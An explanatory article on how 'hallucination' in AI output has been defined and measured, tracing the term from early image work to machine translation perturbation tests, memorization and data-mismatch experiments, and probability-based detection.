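# Hallucination in AI systems: how false but fluent output has been defined in translation, image captioning and language models

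## What the word means and what a definition has to settle

In artificial intelligence, hallucination is the usual name for fluent output that is false or unsupported by the material the system should have followed. Researchers apply the word to translations, image captions, summaries, chatbot answers and reports by software agents. Their definitions differ, so one group may count a sentence as a hallucination while another accepts it as correct.

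*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a translation system that receives a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" and returns "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore." The English is fluent, but the translation names the wrong person, denies the trip and omits the day. In worse cases, the output has nothing to do with the input. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language model. The model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse, and answers that Haruki Murakami won it for his novels about alienation and surrealism.

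The translation system had a source, which is the input that the output should follow, such as a sentence, an image, an article or a retrieved document. Anyone who reads both languages can catch the error by comparing the two sentences, without knowing anything about Michael. The Nobel question has no source. The model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training alone (the parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), and a checker has to consult the prize records. The reference is whatever the checker compares the output with, whether that is the source, a human-written answer, a database or the world.

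### How a model produces text

Both errors come out of the same procedure. Karpathy's 2015 blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* explains it with a network that knows only four letters, h, e, l and o, and trains on the single word "hello". Given "h", the network scores each letter as a candidate for the next one, giving 1.0 to "h", 2.2 to "e", −3.0 to "l" and 4.1 to "o". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That gives "o" about 84 percent and "e", the right letter, about 12.5 percent. Training then adjusts the parameters so that "e" scores a little higher and the other letters a little lower, and repeats this over the whole text many times.

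To generate text, one feeds the network a character, draws the next one at random according to the probabilities it outputs, feeds that character back in, and repeats. Current language models use a different network design and work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but they generate text in the same loop. Translation systems also use this loop, with the source sentence as an additional input, and captioning systems use it with an image.

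Nothing in the loop checks whether a statement is true. Training favours whatever came next in the training text. If many documents repeat a fact, the words that state it will usually get a high probability, which is why the loop often produces true sentences. Where the training text has little on a point, some continuation still has to score highest, and it tends to have the right form because forms recur in the text more often than most facts do. For example, the continuation of "won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023" tends to be the name of a famous novelist or a name that looks like one.

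Karpathy trained a network on 96 megabytes of raw Wikipedia text, and it produced encyclopedia-like pages, one of which included a yahoo.com address that did not exist. Karpathy wrote that the model "just hallucinated it". He then pointed out that the network had opened and closed its brackets correctly. Another sample imitated the site's page files, with an invented timestamp and identification number inside tags that closed in the right order. A reader who took the correct brackets as evidence that the link was real would have been misled.

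Removing the randomness does not help either, because the most probable text may not be sensible, let alone true. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the network favours the most likely characters when it generates text. With the temperature near zero, a network trained on the essays of the investor Paul Graham kept repeating the words "that was a startup".

### From a wanted effect to a fault

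Karpathy used the word with some affection (he captioned a page of fake mathematics "More hallucinated algebraic geometry"), and until then it had mostly named something useful in computing. This use goes back at least to *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986), a doctoral thesis defended at the California Institute of Technology in September 1985. Mjolsness wanted a neural network to clean up images of fingerprints, in which sweat pores leave holes in the ridges and produce false branch points. The network would first learn to make clean, fingerprint-like stripes out of random input, and he would then modify it so that a noisy print came out as a similar print without the noise. He called the first stage "hallucination". It gave the network the right "vocabulary" of outputs, as he put it, before the network had to match a particular fingerprint.

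*Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000), a first version of which appeared as a technical report in September 1999, describes a method for enlarging the tiny faces in surveillance footage. In the most extreme test, the program turned three slightly shifted copies of a picture 12 pixels wide and 16 high into a picture of 96 by 128. For each spot in the large picture, it searched a collection of sharp face photographs for the one that looked most similar there at low resolution, and used its fine detail. The result showed eyebrows and lips for which the input held little evidence. Baker and Kanade wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated".

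Baker and Kanade conceded that the enlargement adds no new information, but they expected that people who saw the sharper picture would be "much more confident" in saying whether they had met the person before. They did not test this with an experiment, but it describes fairly well what would later worry people about chatbots. Ji and colleagues credit the pair with first using the word in computer vision, though Mjolsness's thesis, which is also about processing images, is more than a decade older.

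"Hallucination" became an established term for a fault in AI output towards the end of the 2010s. Liu and colleagues trace this use to machine translation, where the word described translations unrelated to the source text. At about the same time, image captioning researchers began to use it for objects that a caption mentions but the picture does not contain. Ji and colleagues defend borrowing the word by comparing this fault to hallucination in psychology, a perception that feels real but has no outside stimulus. They define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and call this the most inclusive and standard definition.

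By then a broader use was already circulating. On 16 July 2021, Facebook, now Meta, announced a chatbot that could search the internet. In the announcement, *Blender Bot 2.0*, Facebook AI Research complained that earlier models "hallucinate knowledge — that is, confidently state information that isn't correct". Later accounts give the definition as "confident statements that are not true", a phrase that is not in the announcement. Both wordings drop any reference to a source and require instead that the statement be incorrect and, as a new condition, confident. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, newspapers took up the word for the chatbot's false answers, and in 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added an AI sense to its entry.

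### Faithfulness and factuality

Researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is whether the output agrees with its source, from factuality, which is whether it agrees with the facts of the world. If the source says that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday, then "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" is a faithful translation even if he stayed at home, though in that case it is not factual. "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" would be an unfaithful translation of the same source, even though it may be true of some Jerry.

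Researchers differ on whether faithfulness and factuality mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues distinguish the two and treat faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. They also report that some researchers take the source as the "fact", which makes the two words synonyms. The words also become synonyms in work on question answering, where the "source" is often world knowledge as a whole.

If hallucination is the opposite of faithfulness, some hallucinations are true. Users can sometimes prompt a language model to reproduce a real person's email address or telephone number from its training text. Ji and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination, since the address does not occur in the input. But the address is correct, and that is the whole of the privacy problem. The enlarged faces are a milder case. The input did not settle what the eyebrows looked like, yet when Baker and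 Kanade compared their results with the original photographs, the error was well below that of ordinary interpolation. (On a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, the same program did worse than interpolation. Borrowed detail helps when the guess about the subject is right.)

### Six questions

Anyone who defines hallucination has to answer the following questions, though authors often leave some of the answers unstated.

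1. False against which reference? Liu and colleagues give a model a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and ask it where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarization might call this a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage, and a researcher on question answering might call it correct. Naming the reference is therefore not enough when there are two candidates, and the authors also require a policy that says which of them wins. References have dates, too. Facebook AI Research complained that existing models still placed the American football player Tom Brady with the New England Patriots, although he had won the 2021 Super Bowl with Tampa Bay. The announcement puts this down to static memory and keeps "hallucinate" for something worse. Judged against the world of July 2021, however, the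 statement about Brady is simply false.

2. What is the unit: the word, the claim or the whole output? The Nobel answer contains two atomic claims, that is, single statements that a checker can judge by themselves. The claim about the prize is false and the one about Murakami's themes is true. Judged as a whole the answer is a hallucination; judged by claim, half of it is. In the definition of Liu and colleagues, each claim *c* made in response to an input *x* gets a value *T*(*x*, *c*) of true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one value is false. This makes long answers look bad. If each claim had a 2 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims would contain a false one about 18 percent of the time. Facebook AI Research reported that its new chatbot cut hallucinations from 9.1 percent to 3.0 percent, and the announcement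 does not specify whether these are percentages of replies, of claims or of something else.

3. Is it enough that the output is unsupported, or must it be false? Another translation of the bookstore sentence in Ji and colleagues runs "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend." The Chinese mentions neither the happiness nor the friend, and rules out neither. For these authors it is a hallucination all the same, of the kind they call extrinsic, though they grant that such additions can be true and even helpful. Liu and colleagues would mark a claim that the reference leaves open as unknown, and they do not want evaluators to treat unknown claims automatically as hallucinations. The two positions can be brought together by stipulating that the source is complete, so that whatever it omits counts as false. That is a sensible rule for a translation and a harsh one for a conversation.

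4. Must the output be fluent? Most writers assume so, since an error that announces itself deceives nobody. But "nonsensical" is one of the two alternatives in the definition that Ji and colleagues give, and they also write that hallucinated text gives the impression of being fluent and natural. They have a separate word, degeneration, for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. It is hard to see what in their definition would keep the endless sentence about startups out.

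5. Must it be confident? The 2021 announcement makes confidence part of the meaning. Karpathy's web address, on the other hand, has no tone of voice, and he called it hallucinated anyway. Much depends on which sense of confidence is at issue, the wording of the answer or the probability behind it. Wording matters even without a confidence condition, because it changes what the claim is. Liu and colleagues insist that an evaluator must not collapse "X is likely true" into "X is true".

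6. How bad must it be? Suppose the translation had read "Michael went to the bookstore on Friday." One word is wrong. With the source as reference, one false claim suffices for Liu and colleagues, so this is a hallucination. Most of the translation literature, by the account of Ji and colleagues, keeps the word for output completely disconnected from the source, and would file the wrong day under ordinary mistranslation. Tolerance also depends on the task. It is very low for summaries and for text generated from data tables, and higher for open-ended conversation, where designers also want to keep the user engaged. How far a departure goes is in any case a poor guide to how much harm it does. Ji and colleagues warn that a hallucinated translation of the instructions for a medicine could endanger a patient's life. A single wrong digit in the dose could do that, and by the translation researchers'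 usual standard it would not be a hallucination.

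## Translations that change completely when one word is added

Hallucinated translations are hard to study because they are rare. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) points out that hallucinated translations of unaltered text are much rarer than false statements in machine-written summaries or answers. Several early studies therefore provoked them artificially. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) found that they could provoke hallucinations by adding a single token to the sentence being translated. Later authors usually cite this Google paper under the name of Katherine Lee, another member of the team.

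The researchers used the word "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". To count them, they compared two translations with each other, rather than comparing a translation with its source. They translated a sentence, inserted one token into it and translated it again. If the second translation had almost no words in common with the first, they counted a hallucination.

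An online summary of the work, *Hallucination*, gives the details. The main system was a version of Google's translation network of the time, built from LSTMs, an older network design that reads a sentence one token after another. The researchers inserted tokens drawn from the 100 most common in the vocabulary, the 100 rarest, 100 from in between, and punctuation. They placed them at the beginning of the sentence, at the end, second to last, or somewhere in the middle. On a German–English test set from 2016, this produced hallucinations in 73 percent of sentences when the network always chose the most probable next token. The figure was 48 percent with beam search, which keeps several candidate translations and picks the best at the end. A very small network based on the Transformer, the design behind current language models, hallucinated about 15 percent of the time.

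The 73 percent figure is less alarming given how many attempts it may reflect. If the researchers tried every token in every position, they tested each sentence 1,200 times, not counting punctuation, and one failure was probably enough for the sentence to count toward the 73 percent. A single stray word typed by a user is much less likely to cause a failure.

The failures took four forms. Some outputs were grammatical but unrelated to the input. Others were ungrammatical and repeated themselves, or stayed largely in German, or skipped to the end of the sentence. "Untethered" describes the first kind well but hardly fits the third, since a translation that is still in German follows its source too closely.

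### How the test compares two translations

BLEU, the usual automatic score for translations, is based on the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens) that a translation shares with a reference. For each *n* from 1 to 4, precision is the proportion of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a penalty if the translation is shorter than the reference. Scores range from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for identical texts, though many authors multiply them by 100.

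Agarwal and colleagues wanted a score that would change with any shared words, so their adjusted BLEU gives single tokens a weight of 1.0 and pairs a weight of 0.8, and leaves out longer runs. The weights are exponents, so the score is *p*₁ × *p*₂^0.8 times BLEU's brevity penalty, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the precisions for single tokens and pairs.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, simplified the procedure by inserting only common tokens, and only at the beginning of the sentence. They concluded from the earlier experiments that the beginning was the most reliable place to insert a token, and they considered common tokens the most plausible disturbance.

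1. Translate the source sentence *x*. Call the result *y′*.
2. Compare *y′* with the human reference *y*. Keep the sentence only if the adjusted BLEU is above 0.09.
3. Put a token at the beginning of *x* and translate again. Call the result *ỹ*.
4. Compare *ỹ* with *y′*, the model's own first translation. If the adjusted BLEU is below 0.01, record a hallucination.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with every other token in the set.

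One of their German sentences has the reference "that is an undesirable situation, we do not want that situation in the future". One of their models translated the sentence as "this is an unpleasant situation that we're trying to avoid in the future". If punctuation and the "'re" count as separate tokens, 9 of the translation's 15 tokens and 4 of its 14 pairs of adjacent tokens also appear in the reference. The score is therefore 0.6 × (4/14)^0.8, or 0.22, which the penalty for being one token short reduces to 0.21, so the sentence passes step 2. Nothing is wrong with the translation. It scores so low because the human translator chose other words, which is why a threshold of 0.09 makes some sense.

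Suppose that adding a stray token in front of the German had changed the output to "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". (Another of their models did translate the sentence this way, without any stray token, for reasons discussed below.) This output shares four tokens with the first translation ("the", "that", "this" and the full stop) but no pair of neighbouring tokens. So *p*₂ is zero, the score is zero, and the output counts as a hallucination under step 4.

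A third model translated the same sentence with "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades", followed by "but the world has been in the past". Like the translation about the football player, this has nothing to do with unpleasant situations. But it shares the very common word pair "in the" with the first translation, and that is enough that step 4 would not count it as a hallucination. With 3 matching tokens out of 23 and 1 matching pair out of 22, it scores 0.011.

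The test does not require particular values for its two thresholds, and later researchers chose different ones. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) chose theirs after examining outputs by hand. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applies the test by changing the beginning of the translation and leaving the source as it is. In *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022) removed something from the source sentence instead of adding to it.

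| Version of the test | Disturbance | First translation must score above | Second translation must score below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | One token inserted in any of four positions | 0.09 (adjusted BLEU) | 0.01 (adjusted BLEU) |
| Raunak and colleagues | One common token inserted at the beginning | 0.09 (adjusted BLEU) | 0.01 (adjusted BLEU) |
| Xu and colleagues | One token inserted at the beginning, letters deleted, or words capitalized | 0.3 | 0.03 |
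| *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* | A placeholder for an unknown word added to the translation so far | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Shi and colleagues | One character or one word deleted | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The good translation about the unpleasant situation scores 0.20 on ordinary BLEU. Xu and colleagues would have excluded the sentence before adding a word to it, because that score is below their threshold. Setting a high threshold for the original translation makes the contrast with the changed one clearer, but it limits the test to sentences that the model translates in much the same words as the human translator. Hallucination rates from different versions of the test are not comparable.

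The effect also depends on which token is added. According to *Hallucination*, common tokens at the beginning of the sentence disrupted Google's network most reliably. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) reports nearly the reverse for a Romanian–English model. When tokens were added to 200 sentences that the model had translated well, a placeholder for an unknown word badly damaged the translations, especially when it was near the beginning of the sentence. The frequent Romanian word "e" was less likely to cause hallucinations. The placeholder affected an Estonian–English model much less.

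### Altered and unaltered inputs

Raunak and colleagues said the literature lacked clear categories of hallucination, and proposed some. The test records hallucinations under perturbation, in which a tiny change to the input produces a drastically different translation. A natural hallucination is a severely inadequate translation of an unaltered input. They divided natural hallucinations into detached ones, which are fluent but completely inadequate, and oscillatory ones, which are inadequate and contain repeated n-grams.

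In the researchers' example of a detached hallucination, the German source sentence says that one can only establish something if the controls are rigorous. The output begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and goes on to call it a privilege to fight. In their example of an oscillatory hallucination, the source sentence says that production reached 30 million pizzas in 1995, and the output keeps returning to the United States and where it "has been". The inputs are natural, but both outputs come from an experiment in which the researchers had deliberately corrupted the training data.

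Raunak and colleagues left out the shortened outputs and copies of the source that the Google team had included, to separate hallucination from other faults. In their survey, Ji and colleagues adopted the categories, and in 2022 other researchers added degrees of severity.

A natural hallucination can be "fluent or otherwise", so a garbled translation that does not repeat itself belongs to the class but to neither of its two types. Repetition counts as a sign of hallucination only when the translation is also inadequate. For example, the training data contain a German sentence that consists of "mjam" four times, and its reference translation, "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", is correct.

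Whether an input counts as altered depends on who made the change. Xu and colleagues took an English sentence about the organization Republicans Abroad, which their system translated well into Chinese, and deleted a few letters, leaving misspellings such as "Repulicans" and "runing". The system then produced a Chinese sentence about the right of administrators to retain or delete comments. This is a hallucination under perturbation because the researchers removed the letters. If a user had made the same typos by accident, the same output would be a natural hallucination.

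### Sentences learned by heart

Raunak and colleagues suspected that the sentences whose translations change completely when one token is added are those the model has memorized. To measure memorization, they trained ten small Transformers, each with 42 million parameters, on a small collection of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. Each model trained on a different random selection of about 101,000 pairs, so each pair was in the training data of some models but not others. A pair's memorization value is the average score on that pair of the models that trained on it, minus the average score of the models that did not. The value is near zero when models translate the sentence about equally well whether or not they trained on the pair, and near 1 when only the models that trained on it can produce its translation.

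They then took the 100 sentences with the highest memorization values and 100 random ones from the rest, and put each of 30 common tokens in front of every sentence. When they calculated memorization with chrF, which measures overlap in runs of characters, 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences led to a hallucination at least once, compared with 1 of the 100 random ones. The memorized sentences produced 431 hallucinations in at most 3,000 attempts, so even in this group roughly six in seven attempts did not cause one.

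The size of the contrast depends on the measure of memorization. When the researchers used BLEU instead of chrF, 42 memorized sentences and 2 random ones led to hallucinations. When they gave credit only for translations that matched the reference exactly, the figures were 8 and 4. They attributed the smaller difference to the coarseness of exact matching, which is reasonable, since it gives no credit to a translation with one word out of place.

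The most memorized sentences are strange, and include "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", an exchange that alternates between "move" and "no", and a rule for adding even and odd numbers. Raunak and colleagues note that these look different from ordinary training sentences and leave the matter to future work. Small changes in wording can sharply lower the adjusted BLEU score of short, repetitive sentences. If the added token had led the model to write "yum, yum, yum, yum", which is a fair translation, no pair of tokens would have matched the first version, and the translation would have counted as a hallucination. Some of the 51 may therefore reflect the kind of sentence rather than memorization, but probably not all, because the gap between the memorized and random sentences is so wide.

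### Training pairs that do not match

Raunak and colleagues had a simpler explanation for natural hallucinations, which was that some of the training translations are wrong. Collections gathered from the web include pairs in which the English has nothing to do with the German, and they thought that particular patterns of mismatch would cause particular kinds of hallucination. To test this, they added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the 160,000 good ones, about 12 percent of the total, in four patterns.

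In the first pattern, no German or English sentence was repeated. In the second, 21 German sentences occurred 1,000 times each, always with the same wrong translation. The third also repeated 21 German sentences 1,000 times each, but with a different wrong translation every time. The fourth paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 different German ones. The researchers trained one model on each pattern and one on the clean data, tested all five on a probe set of 21 German sentences, and identified the hallucinations by hand.

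The model trained on clean data produced no hallucinations on the probe set. When the training data paired repeated German sentences with varying translations, 16 of the 21 outputs (76 percent) were oscillatory, including the sentence about the United States and the past two decades. This makes sense, because a model that has seen one German sentence with a thousand unrelated translations can learn nothing from the German about what comes next, and does best by predicting whatever is common in English. However, this model had trained on all 21 probe sentences, so the experiment shows what happens to inputs that had inconsistent translations in training and is little evidence about new inputs.

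The fourth pattern is more informative here because the German probe sentences were not in its training data. The model still hallucinated on 9 of the 21, and 8 of those 9 outputs copied English sentences from the training data word for word. The football player example comes from this model. Even the first pattern, in which neither side of the probe set had appeared, led to 7 hallucinations. The same patterns gave lower figures for translation from English into German. Repeated sources with varying translations led to 10 oscillatory outputs out of 21, and the other two patterns led to 2 and 3 hallucinations. With 21 sentences, a single output changes a rate by almost five percentage points.

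BLEU, the usual quality score, hardly changed. On the regular German–English test set, the clean model scored 33.65 out of 100, and the four models trained with mismatched pairs scored between 33.26 and 34.03. The damage probably showed so little because the test sentences came from the same collection as the good pairs, while the mismatched pairs came from another. A developer who looked only at BLEU would have had no reason to hold back the model that hallucinated about football players.

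### Instability and detachment

The Google team wanted to find translations that are unrelated to their source, but tested for translations that change completely when one word is added to the input. The two problems often occur together. When they don't, the test counts a translation that changes even if it is still related to the source, and misses an unrelated one that stays the same.

The test applies only to sentences that the model translates tolerably well to begin with, so it excludes the inputs on which a model always hallucinates. A model's output can be detached from the source and still be perfectly stable. The "blood alone" sentence, the paper's own example of a detached hallucination, shares no token with its reference except the full stop, so it scores zero in step 2 and the procedure discards it before inserting anything. The model with repeated sources and fixed wrong translations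 had learned 21 false translations and reproduced every one exactly. For the sentence about the unpleasant situation it gave "that is what she said", which step 2 would also discard.

A translation can change a good deal and still be about its source. Shi and colleagues deleted one character at a time from English sentences, which gave them 14,722 altered versions, and translated these into Chinese with a model trained on a million sentence pairs from United Nations documents. The translations of 96 versions fell below the second threshold. Checking these by hand, they found that in 78 the model had only mistranslated the altered word. For example, when "Occupational health and occupational risks" lost the "l" in "health", the model produced the Chinese for "occupational ethics and occupational dangers". The only real error was "ethics", but the model also used different words for "and" and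 "risks" than the reference did, so the two had only "occupational" in common. The other 18 translations had severe errors. In ten, the model copied English characters instead of translating, in five it left out part of the text, and in three the translation had no relation to the source. In one of these three, "Maternal breastfeeding" without its first letter became a phrase about raising funds for United Nations peacekeeping.

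Shi and colleagues set a stricter first threshold than the 2018 test but a looser second one. They also scored the second translation against the human reference, which lowers the score for every synonym. Comparing it with the model's own first translation, as Raunak and colleagues do, should let fewer harmless cases through. Still, only 3 of the 96 candidates were unrelated to their source, a poor yield for a procedure meant to find such output. When Shi and colleagues trained the model on ten times as much text, they found 119 candidates, none of them unrelated to its source. They generally avoided calling their errors hallucinations, saying that other authors use the word inconsistently.

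*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, which also measures perturbation in much larger systems, changes the definition to require a "significantly lower quality translation" rather than a very different one. With a first threshold as low as 0.09, the added token could in principle turn a bad translation into a good one, and the earlier definition would count the improvement as a hallucination. The new wording excludes such improvements, but it also covers a translation that loses a "not", which is significantly worse but is still related to the source.

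It is not settled whether the network disregards the source when it fails the test. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* reports that it largely does in hallucinations provoked by altering the translation so far. Xu and colleagues estimated how much the source and the preceding translation each contributed to every output token. In hallucinations caused by altering the source, the source contributed slightly more than it did in sound translations. However, most of that contribution came from the same few source tokens at each step, whereas in a sound translation the contributions move along the sentence. The resulting text can fairly be called "detached", but the word may be wrong for what the network does.

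A developer can also improve a model's result on the test without doing much to reduce detachment. Agarwal and colleagues reduced hallucinations significantly by adding disturbed sentences to the training data, but according to *Hallucination*, the benefit was limited to the kinds of token and the positions used in training.

Natural hallucinations have no first translation to compare with, so someone has to check the output against the source. Raunak and colleagues did this by hand for their 21 probe sentences and devised an automatic estimate for larger sets. The estimate flags a translation that meets two conditions. A separate program must rank it among the 1 percent least similar in meaning to their sources, and it must either repeat itself more than its source does or appear as the translation of several different sources. The estimate missed most oscillatory outputs, because few of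 them fell into the bottom 1 percent. It also flagged 41 pairs in the original training collection, before the researchers had added any mismatches. That collection gives "it looks like the technological problem is solved" as the reference for a German sentence that means "and we had no idea where he was". A correct translation of this sentence would fail step 2 of the perturbation test, while a hallucination that matched the reference word for word would pass.

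## Hallucinations in ordinary translation, sorted and counted

Adding stray tokens or corrupting the training data yields enough hallucinations to study, but it does not show what a translation system does with ordinary text. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, therefore searched for natural hallucinations, without altering the training data or the input sentences. They trained a Transformer with about 77 million parameters on two thirds of a standard collection of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs. They used a program to remove badly matched pairs from the remaining third, which left about 1.3 million German sentences for the model to translate.

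### Detachment from the source

Guerreiro and colleagues call a translation a hallucination if it is detached from the source. They do not count mistranslated names and dates, because a wrong name is still a failed translation of the name in the source, though they describe wrong names as "rather critical" for systems in commercial use. They also leave out omissions, which the Google team had counted. Ji and colleagues give "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" as an example of hallucination, but under the detachment criterion it would probably be an ordinary error, since it is still about a person and a bookstore.

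Raunak and colleagues described detached hallucinations as completely inadequate. Guerreiro and colleagues found that many fluent hallucinations keep something of the source, so they distinguished strongly detached translations from fully detached ones. In their example of strong detachment, the German source is a complaint that bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm. The model translated it as "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." This keeps the city and mentions transport but omits the complaint about prices.

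In the example of full detachment, the German text is an invitation to move into the rooms, open the windows on the view, breathe deeply and marvel. The model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Both sentences would fit in a hotel brochure, but the model gave the same translation for a phrase unrelated to hotels, about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming.

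Oscillatory hallucinations remain a separate class. In one, a sentence explaining that "aporia" is the term for a case where the rules make compromise impossible was translated as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

The boundary between strong detachment and ordinary error is the hardest to draw. Two professional translators labelled the same 400 translations, and their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment. One example shows the difficulty. A German speaker is pleased about every day he feels so well, but the model wrote "I look forward to seeing you every day!" The German verb can mean either "be pleased" or "look forward", depending on the preposition, so the output may be a failed attempt to translate the sentence, which is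 the reason the researchers gave for excluding wrong names.

They defended their criterion by showing that several automatic detection methods usually flagged the same hallucination, whereas most other errors were flagged by only one. This is good evidence that the two groups differ overall, though it does not help much with a borderline case like the German speaker's.

### What the translators found

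The 1.3 million translations were too many to read, so the researchers used ten automatic methods to select suspicious ones. For each method that gives a score, they took the 250 worst-scoring translations and another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4 percent. They then added the translations flagged by the other methods and removed duplicates, which left 3,415. The professional translators saw each source sentence with the model's output and answered yes-or-no questions about what was wrong.

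They judged 2,048 of the translations correct, which is 60 percent of a set chosen because its translations looked bad. Another 1,073 had errors but were not hallucinations. The remaining 294 were hallucinations, of which 86 were oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached.

Hallucinations make up 9 percent of the set, but this is not the model's hallucination rate, because the researchers deliberately filled the set with suspicious translations. If these 294 were the only hallucinations among the 1.3 million translations, the rate would be about 0.02 percent, or one in 4,400. The true rate is probably higher, since the translators saw only a sample of the suspicious outputs, but the study does not establish how much higher. Earlier researchers reported rates of 0.2 to 2 percent, with noisier data or weaker models.

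*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) gives 323 hallucinations instead of 294, and 1,044 lesser errors, for the same dataset. The total is 1,367 in both counts, so 29 translations have apparently moved from lesser errors to hallucinations. The paper also states that no "canonical" classification of hallucinations exists.

The 118 fully detached translations consist of only 44 different texts. Raunak and colleagues had found mostly exact copies of training sentences among the hallucinations of one of their models. Here only 4 of the 44 texts were exact copies, though the others contained long stretches that occur frequently in the training data. Memorized text plays a part in both cases, but a search for exact copies would have missed most of it here.

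### Low probability as a warning sign

Most existing detection methods did badly on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had treated a chrF score below 1 percent, measured against the human translation, as a sign of hallucination. This cutoff flagged two of the 1.3 million translations. Almost any two English sentences share some short runs of characters, so even an unrelated translation rarely scores that low.

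Raunak and colleagues' rules caught little more. The rule for excessive repetition found 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations, with no false alarms. The rule for identical outputs from several different sources flagged 47 translations, of which 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct.

Almost all the translations were correct when the model's attention (the weights with which it draws on each source token) concentrated on the marker that ends the sentence, although researchers had also believed this pattern meant that the model was ignoring the source. COMET-QE, a program that rates translations without a human reference, missed nearly all the fully detached translations. The study's researchers suspect that such programs are trained on too few very bad translations to rank them properly.

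The best practical detector relies on the token probabilities that the model computes anyway as it generates a translation. The sequence log-probability is the average of their logarithms:

(1/*L*) × [log *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *P*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) + … + log *P*(*y*_L | *y*₁ … *y*_(L−1), *x*)]

Here *x* is the source and *y*₁ to *y*_L are the *L* tokens of the translation. Dividing by *L* keeps long translations from looking suspicious just because they are long. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 12 percent, and so do two tokens with a probability of 0.35 each. But the average log-probability is −0.11 in the first case and −1.05 in the second, so only the short translation looks doubtful.

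This score detected hallucinations about as well as the ordinary version of COMET, which needs a human translation for comparison and so cannot check a new sentence that a user types in. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that the model tends to have low confidence when it hallucinates. A reader who sees only the words cannot tell, because the sentence about friendly staff reads as smoothly as a correct translation.

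However, a translation with low probability is not always a hallucination. The researchers drew 200 translations at random from those flagged by this score, and a third were correct. The selection of the dataset could also have favoured the finding, because it excluded any hallucination that none of the ten methods ranked as suspicious. This bias is probably modest, since some of the methods compared the output with a human translation and did not depend on the model's confidence.

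For each of the same 200 translations, the researchers generated ten alternatives while switching off random parts of the network, then used COMET-QE to choose the best. The proportion of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 percent, and the number of hallucinations fell by two thirds. The model could evidently translate most of these sentences, and the researchers attributed most hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. Some replacements counted as correct were still flawed, such as one about mobile phones that can do everything "except on laundry and dustproofing".

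### A hundred translation directions

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, also by Guerreiro, Martins and colleagues, covers more than 100 translation directions, many with far less training text than German–English. The models tested were three sizes of M2M, a family of models from Meta that translates among 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a compact model derived from the largest of the three. The main test text was 2,009 sentences from Wikipedia.

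The team identified hallucinations without having translators judge the outputs. To find detached hallucinations, they estimated how much the source had contributed to each output and flagged those where it had contributed unusually little, unless other programs rated the translation as good. This differs from the 2022 meaning of "detached", which described how the output read to a translator. Guerreiro and colleagues had listed as a limitation that they did not measure whether the model had used the source. For oscillatory hallucinations, the team required the most frequent four-token sequence in the translation to occur at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source.

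The table gives hallucination rates, as percentages, for translation between English and 32 other languages. The median rate across the translation directions in each group is in brackets.

| Model and number of parameters | Languages with little training text | Medium amount | Large amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 2.35 (0.57) | 0.055 (0.02) | 0.005 (0) |
| M2M, 418 million | 15.20 (2.86) | 0.254 (0.05) | 0.025 (0) |
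| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.53 (1.42) | 0.110 (0) | 0.010 (0) |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.22 (2.19) | 0.034 (0) | 0 (0) |

In the first group, the average hallucination rates for M2M are above 10 percent but the medians are below 3 percent, so a few very bad directions account for most of the problem. Some directions that do not involve English were even worse. The middle-sized M2M hallucinated in nearly half of its translations in directions such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu. The smallest model, SMaLL100, did best where text was scarce, so size alone does not explain the differences. The team suggests that SMaLL100 benefited from training on equal amounts of text for every direction and a design that makes it rely more on the source.

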